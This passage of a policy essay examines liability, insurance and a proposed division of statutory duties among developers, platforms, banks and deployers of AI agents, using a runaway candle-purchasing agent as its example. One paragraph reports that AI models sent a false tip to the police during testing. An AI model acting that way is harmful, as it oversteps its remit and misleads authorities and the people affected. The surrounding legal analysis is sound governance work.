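But under proportionate liability, if one company can't pay its share, the injured person bears that loss, even though she had no part in choosing the agent, its software or its owner. She must also prove how much each company contributed to the harm, which can be very hard when an agent's records are spread across several firms. Under joint liability, she can collect first and leave the companies, which have the records, to divide the bill among themselves. A platform can also protect itself by checking that its customers are insured, which a passer-by can't do.

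Joint liability is therefore the better rule for injured outsiders, with any insolvent company's share divided among the solvent ones. In claims based on fault, a company that met its own duties to limit the agent and was not otherwise careless would owe nothing. Proportionate liability is easier to defend when companies in the chain claim business losses from each other, because they chose to do business together and could have asked for security.

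### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would cover the missing €30,000 without making another company pay it. Drivers in the EU already have to insure against injuring others, and each country has a fund for the victims of uninsured drivers. The product liability directive lets governments set up similar funds for people who can't recover anything because the liable company is insolvent.

Compulsory insurance can also make a poor deployer more careful. The deployer in the earlier example, with €10,000 of assets, had no reason to spend €200 a year on precautions because it couldn't lose more than it owned. An insurer would have to cover the full expected harm of €2,000 a year, from a 2% chance of losing €100,000. If it added a quarter for its own costs, the premium would be €2,500, or €750 for a deployer whose precautions prevent 70% of the harm. Spending €200 on precautions would then cut the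 deployer's premium by €1,750.

Insurance gives deployers a financial reason to take precautions only if insurers can tell careful deployers from careless ones and charge them lower premiums. Agents are promising here because the platform can confirm electronically that a spending cap or stop control is on. An insurer would find it harder to check whether a manager reads the applications she approves.

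A more serious problem is that many agents can fail at once for the same reason. If 100,000 deployers each pay €2,500 a year, the insurer collects €250 million, enough to cover about 2,000 separate claims of €100,000 and its own costs. But many of those deployers may use the same model. If one faulty update caused harm at a tenth of them, claims of the same size would total €1 billion. Car accidents seldom share a cause in this way. Insurers also have little past data to estimate the risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. If no insurer would sell the cover, a law requiring deployers to buy it would effectively ban them from using agents.

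It would be sensible to require insurance first for agents that can injure people or cause large losses to outsiders, and to cap the required cover, with a public or industry fund paying for losses above the cap. A platform could buy one policy for all its customers and add the cost to its fees, so that small shops wouldn't have to negotiate. The candle retailer should be free to decide whether to insure against a possible €14,400 loss from buying too many candles.

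### Can liability replace duties set in advance?

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than safety regulation when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and that it saves administrative costs because the legal system acts only after harm occurs. He argued that regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued.

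The law can therefore leave the size of a spending cap to the retailer, which knows its own sales and bears the loss. A duty set in advance is more useful when an agent might send a thousand messages to strangers or reject applicants unfairly, because the harms may be so small or hidden that nobody will sue.

Supporters of liability can also argue that rules go out of date. A regulator that wrote detailed requirements for agents in 2024 would have missed much of what agents do now, whereas a court can ask what care was reasonable at the time of the harm. This is a good reason to keep duties to limit agents general, such as a duty to provide a working stop control. But it is a weaker reason to have no such duties, because a small platform can install a stop control today but can't know what a judge will consider reasonable in three years.

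Ramakrishnan points out that developers find many of the risks of new models themselves, and that the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look. If a developer tests its model and learns that it confuses units in one order in 100, the test report could become the main evidence against it. A developer that never ran the test would have no report to disclose. Higher damages can't solve this problem, because they give developers more reason to avoid looking for risks as well as more reason to take care. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the United States urgently needs rules set in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts able to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

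Even the White House seems to need some of the information such rules would provide. In October, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and remedy any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. Victims can't sue over incidents they don't know about. A legal duty to test and report would make lawsuits more effective and stop developers from gaining an advantage by not looking for problems.

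Duties can't replace liability either, because legislators won't foresee every failure. Suppose a platform offers every control the law requires, but learns that its connector sometimes sends the same order twice and does nothing for a month. The platform would pass an inspection, but it should still have to pay for the duplicate deliveries. A law that sets these duties should therefore state that compliance is evidence of care and not a complete defence.

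## Drafting a division of duties: a worked example

A legislator who wants duties as well as liability has to decide which company each duty applies to, and what happens when the companies in the chain change. Three published approaches divide duties across a whole chain, and each would have applied differently to the candle order.

### Three ways to divide a whole chain

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), an earlier paper for the think tank CERRE, proposes different rules before and after release. Before an agent goes on sale, one company, such as the system's provider, would have primary responsibility for compliance, and the others would assist it. This would keep companies from duplicating checks and give the responsible company a good reason to press its suppliers for information. After release, when unforeseen harms may arise, every company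 would have to make sure that it and all the others had the information needed to comply and resolve incidents.

Under this plan, the agent platform would test the purchasing agent before renting it out. But the retailer sets the task, budget and approvals afterwards, so most limits on an agent fall in the period when the plan doesn't say which company is responsible. Sharing information would help the companies work out how the candle order happened, but it wouldn't oblige any of them to stop it. Meyers and colleagues accept that some roles may still need specific duties. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the project, each fill several roles in the chain and may prefer rules that leave those roles undefined.

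The Future Society, a nonprofit, would give every company duties from the start. In the 2025 talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, which previewed the organisation's report, Staes-Polet matched these duties to each company's expertise, resources and information. To identify risks, for example, model developers would map the broad ways agents could cause harm, system providers would work out more specific scenarios, and deployers would do little more than fill in a form. Model developers would bear "a particular responsibility" because of their resources and technical skill.

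For the candle agent, the developer might list wrong quantities as a risk, and the platform might narrow this to orders in the wrong unit. A form might then ask the retailer for the size of its largest normal order. If the platform had turned the answer, perhaps 60 cartons, into an enforced setting, it could have stopped the order for 400. The plan is less convincing where it gives developers more duties because they are rich and skilled, since even a rich and skilled developer can't enforce a budget that it can't see.

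Under Australian work safety law, what each business must do depends instead on how much control it has. Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Bill* (2025) is a template with no legal force of its own, but most Australian states and territories have enacted a version of it. When several businesses have the same duty, each must meet it as far as it can influence and control the matter, and must consult and cooperate with the others, according to Safe Work Australia's *More than one person can have the same duty* (2023). *Primary duty of care*, guidance from South Australia's regulator, SafeWork SA, gives the example of a labour-hire firm that sends workers to another company. Both firms owe the workers a duty of care, and neither can contract out of it.

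An agent platform resembles the labour-hire firm, since it supplies the agent while the retailer directs the agent's work. If the retailer later runs its own software, this rule needs no amendment, because the duty falls on whoever has the controls. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) gives another reason to look at control. When human and AI contributions can't be separated, a court may never establish who caused a harm, but it can still ask who was best placed to control the risk beforehand.

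The drawback of assigning duties by actual control is uncertainty. A platform and a retailer could argue for a year over which had more influence over a spending cap, and neither would know its duties until they settled it. A sensible draft would name the company responsible for each limit in ordinary cases and use actual control to decide unusual ones. It could also borrow CERRE's duty to share information after release and The Future Society's idea of asking deployers only for what they know.

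### A draft for the purchasing agent

In the table, the retailer chooses every limit because it knows its own business. The main duty holder must make each limit work, and the backup must act if the main duty holder's control fails.

| Bound | Main duty holder | Backup | Event that moves the duty | Evidence to keep | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Retailer: write the task down and check the agent's work against it | Agent platform: withhold tools the task doesn't need | The platform adds a function nobody requested. It is responsible for that function until the retailer accepts it | Dated task statement and list of active tools | Order to correct, then a small fine |
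| Tools and permissions | Agent platform: block requests outside the permissions | Wholesaler and other connected services: withdraw access when asked | The retailer switches off a check or runs the software itself, and takes over the duty | Every request, the decision on it and the permissions in force | Daily penalty until the block works |
| Spending | Agent platform: allow no payments until the retailer sets caps, then enforce them | Bank: enforce the card limit the retailer chose | The retailer asks the bank to stop the agent. After fifteen minutes, the bank is responsible for new payments | The caps, who set them and when, and the running total | The company whose control failed pays the resulting loss |
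| Running time | Agent platform: end each session at its limit | Model developer: stop answering an agent that has used up its allowance | Another company takes over running the agent, and with it the duty | Start and stop times and number of requests | Daily penalty until the limit works |
| Stopping | Agent platform: supply a stop control, and halt the agent if an alert goes unanswered | Bank and cloud provider: cut off the named agent when the account holder asks | The platform reports that it can't stop the agent. The backups must then act without waiting for the retailer | Time of each alert, reply and stop, and the result of the latest test | Daily penalty, then suspension of the agent's access to payments |

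The platform has four of the five main duties because those limits take effect through its software. Hacker and Holweg want oversight to move to the orchestration layer for a similar reason. Under the invented cost figures used earlier, the platform was also the better choice if only one company could have a duty.

The developer's only duty in the table is a backup, which the developer can perform without knowing anything about the candle business. The platform gives each agent its own access key and tells the developer how many requests to accept from that key in a night. If restocking normally takes 60 requests, a limit of 500 leaves plenty of room for a busy night but stops an agent stuck in a loop.

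If the platform fails to enforce a spending cap, it should pay the retailer's actual loss, and the retailer should have to take reasonable steps to return the goods. Suppose the retailer sets a cap of €2,500 per order, the platform fails to enforce it, and 400 cartons arrive for €14,400. The retailer needed only 34. If the wholesaler takes back the other 366 for 80% of their price, the retailer loses about €2,635. A rule that made the platform repay everything above the cap would give the retailer €11,900, far more than it had lost.

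The column on events that move a duty rests on the least evidence. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says researchers still need to work out when duties to monitor, intervene or compensate should pass from one company to another. The fifteen minutes in the spending row, for example, is a guess that a regulator should test with banks before putting it into law.

### Three illustrative clauses

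These clauses show how a statute could express the main parts of the table. They don't come from any existing law or bill.

> **Illustration A: spending limits**
>
> (1) An agent platform must not let an agent spend money until the deployer has set a limit for each payment and for each month.
>
> (2) The platform must refuse any payment that would exceed either limit.
>
> (3) The platform must ensure that an agent cannot change its own limits.

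> **Illustration B: duties follow control**
>
> (1) A company that can influence or control whether an agent stays within a limit must take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that it does.
>
> (2) A contract cannot remove this duty, or transfer it to a company that does not also receive the control.
>
> (3) A company that gives up a control to avoid this duty keeps the duty.

> **Illustration C: handing over a limit**
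>
> (1) A company that wants to stop operating a limit must keep operating it until another company confirms in writing that it has taken over and tested the limit.
>
> (2) If no company confirms this within seven days, the first company must give the deployer two days' notice and then stop the agent.

Illustration B adapts the Australian rule and covers companies that the table leaves out, such as the supplier of a connector whose "quantity" field has no unit. A longer list of named roles would be a poor substitute. According to Access Partnership's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026), IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper on Singapore's private law, maps nine kinds of actor, from model developers to harmed outsiders, and even that list isn't meant to be exhaustive.

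The phrase "reasonably practicable" also comes from Australian law. Safe Work Australia explains it as doing everything a business reasonably can to keep people safe. Illustration A omits this qualification because a platform can easily tell whether a customer has entered a cap, and software can compare a payment with the cap.

Illustration C makes stopping the agent the default when responsibility is unclear. IMDA similarly advises organisations to deny an agent's individual action when the human approver is unreachable. The notice period matters because a shop whose purchasing agent stops without warning may run out of stock.

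### Changing one fact at a time

A draft that works for the candle retailer may fail in a slightly different case. The next table shows who would hold each main duty if one fact changed.

| Changed fact | Task | Tools and permissions | Spending | Running time | Stopping | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | Halt the machine from outside, or warn the retailer of faults in the model |
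| The developer also runs the platform | Retailer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Check running time independently |
| The user is a private individual | Platform, through default settings | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform | Answer an alert |
| The platform is abroad | Retailer | Platform, on paper | Platform on paper, bank in practice | Platform, on paper | Platform on paper, bank for payments | Enforce limits on tools and running time from within reach of a regulator |
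| The retailer raises the budget tenfold overnight | Retailer | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform | Question the increase |

#### The retailer runs its own open-weight model

All the platform's duties pass to the retailer, and most of the backups disappear. The developer never sees the agent's requests, and no cloud provider can switch off a machine in the retailer's back office. The bank can still enforce a card limit, which now matters much more. The sanction for overspending no longer serves a purpose, because the retailer would be compensating itself for the surplus candles. Fines still make sense if the agent harms outsiders.

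IMDA's case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with permissive default settings, illustrates the work involved. It advises organisations not to use OpenClaw unmodified for financial transactions, and to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. For example, the retailer could set a €2,500 cap and then tell the agent to order €2,501 worth of soap.

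The developer would also find it hard to warn this retailer about a newly discovered fault, since it may not know who has downloaded the model. Meyers and colleagues suggest that the websites and cloud services that distribute models could pass on news of serious incidents and updates, though the AI Act barely provides for these companies. The draft could require them to offer a mailing list for warnings, but the warnings would not reach anyone who copied the model from somewhere else.

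#### The developer also runs the platform

This barely changes the written duties, because the company holds those of both roles. But the company now runs both the limit on running time and its backup, so one fault in its software could disable both. The draft should therefore require a separate company to run the backup. The cloud provider could do this by switching off a machine that runs past an agreed hour, unless the provider belongs to the same corporate group. In that case, the group should at least run the backup on separate software under separate staff.

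#### The user is a private individual

If a parent uses the agent to buy Christmas presents, the duty to write down a task and supervise the agent no longer applies, and the platform has to protect the parent through cautious default settings. The UK law on self-driving cars, which interface cites, is a partial precedent because it protects a user who has no effective control over the vehicle.

The parent does control the budget, though. If the platform sets an initial cap of €200 and she raises it to €1,000, she bears the loss from a bad €900 purchase. If the agent spends €1,400, the platform should pay for the loss its broken cap caused. She has no duty to answer alerts, so the platform's duty to halt the agent when nobody replies becomes the main safeguard while she is asleep.

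#### The platform is abroad

The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are established, and the draft could do the same. But collecting a daily penalty from a company with no European office or assets would be harder. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can, in certain circumstances, ask other companies to restrict access to the software interfaces through which customers reach an AI system. The draft would need a similar power for agents that are not high-risk. Using it would also cut off careful customers, so it can only be a last resort.

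The AI Act already requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU. That representative mainly keeps documents and deals with the authorities, which doesn't help a retailer stop an agent at 3 a.m. The draft should require a foreign platform to name a European company that can operate the stop control and afford any penalties. Until a platform does so, banks could refuse to issue cards for its agents. That refusal would protect the retailer's money but do little for a wholesaler whose website the agent keeps overloading.

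#### The budget rises tenfold overnight

In this example, someone raises the agent's monthly budget from €20,000 to €200,000, but everyone's duties stay the same. This is a problem because, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, an agent's risks can grow when it gains new powers without any increase in the legal duties around it.

If the cap on each order stays at €2,500, the agent still can't buy 400 cartons of candles in one order, but it can place 80 orders of the maximum size in a month instead of eight. If that cap also rises tenfold, to €25,000, none of the checks would stop the original mistake.

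IMDA advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions greater than their own. A shop assistant who may spend €500 therefore shouldn't be able to authorise an agent to spend €200,000. IMDA also describes Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which can require new approval for a command that resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. The draft could similarly require that an increase to more than double the old budget take effect only after a second authorised person confirms it, or after 24 hours if the business has only one such person. A retailer with a Christmas rush would wait a day at most.

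If the law sets stricter duties for agents that can spend more than, say, €1 million a year, the new budget would also cross that threshold. The platform should then delay the increase until the retailer has met those duties.

### How drafts fail, and how to tell

Even when the table assigns every duty to a company, the agent may have no working limit. Suppose the platform doesn't check the size of orders because the retailer's card has a limit, but the bank limits only the card's monthly total because it expects the platform to check individual orders. Each company has a reasonable explanation, yet the order for 400 cartons goes through. Such gaps become more likely as more companies are involved. IMDA's nine actors, for example, include one company that supplies orchestration software and another that runs it for a client, so even the platform's duties could belong to either.

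The sign of this failure is that neither company can produce a record of refusing an order for being too large. If the agent is new or has never exceeded its limit, a regulator can ask the retailer to try ordering goods for €2,501, first with only the bank's limit switched off and then with only the platform's. If the first order succeeds, the platform isn't checking, and if the second succeeds, the bank isn't. The Australian duty to consult would help if it required the companies to write down which of them checks each figure.

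A disclaimer can also move a duty only on paper. A platform's new terms might make the retailer "solely responsible for limiting the agent's running time" although the settings page contains no time limit. A drafter can spot this by comparing who could change or enforce the limit before the contract with who can afterwards. If the same company still controls it, the duty hasn't really moved, and under Illustration B it would stay with the platform. Access Partnership expects broad disclaimers to attract scrutiny from regulators and judges, and advises companies to treat disclosure of known limitations as a legal matter. If the platform disclosed in the contract that there was no time limit, it would at least be honest with the retailer, but this wouldn't help the owner of an overloaded website.

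The opposite mistake is to give a duty to someone who has no control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes responsibility that follows "proximity rather than control" and falls on a person who lacked the authority, information, tools or time to intervene. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the candle case, the retailer might name its night manager as the agent's supervisor but give her an account that can only view orders.

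*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing such powers with the access the person has, because an administrator's demonstration proves little. The night manager should therefore try to stop a test order from her own account, during her shift, before the platform sends it to the wholesaler. If she can't, the retailer should give her a working stop control or move the duty to somebody who has one.

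Sometimes the supervisor has the right controls but no time to use them. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A manager who approves 240 orders in a month, rejects none and takes two seconds over each is probably not reading them. Having no rejections proves little on its own, since the agent may have made no mistakes. Adding an obviously wrong test order, such as 400 cartons of candles for one small shop, would show whether she is paying attention.
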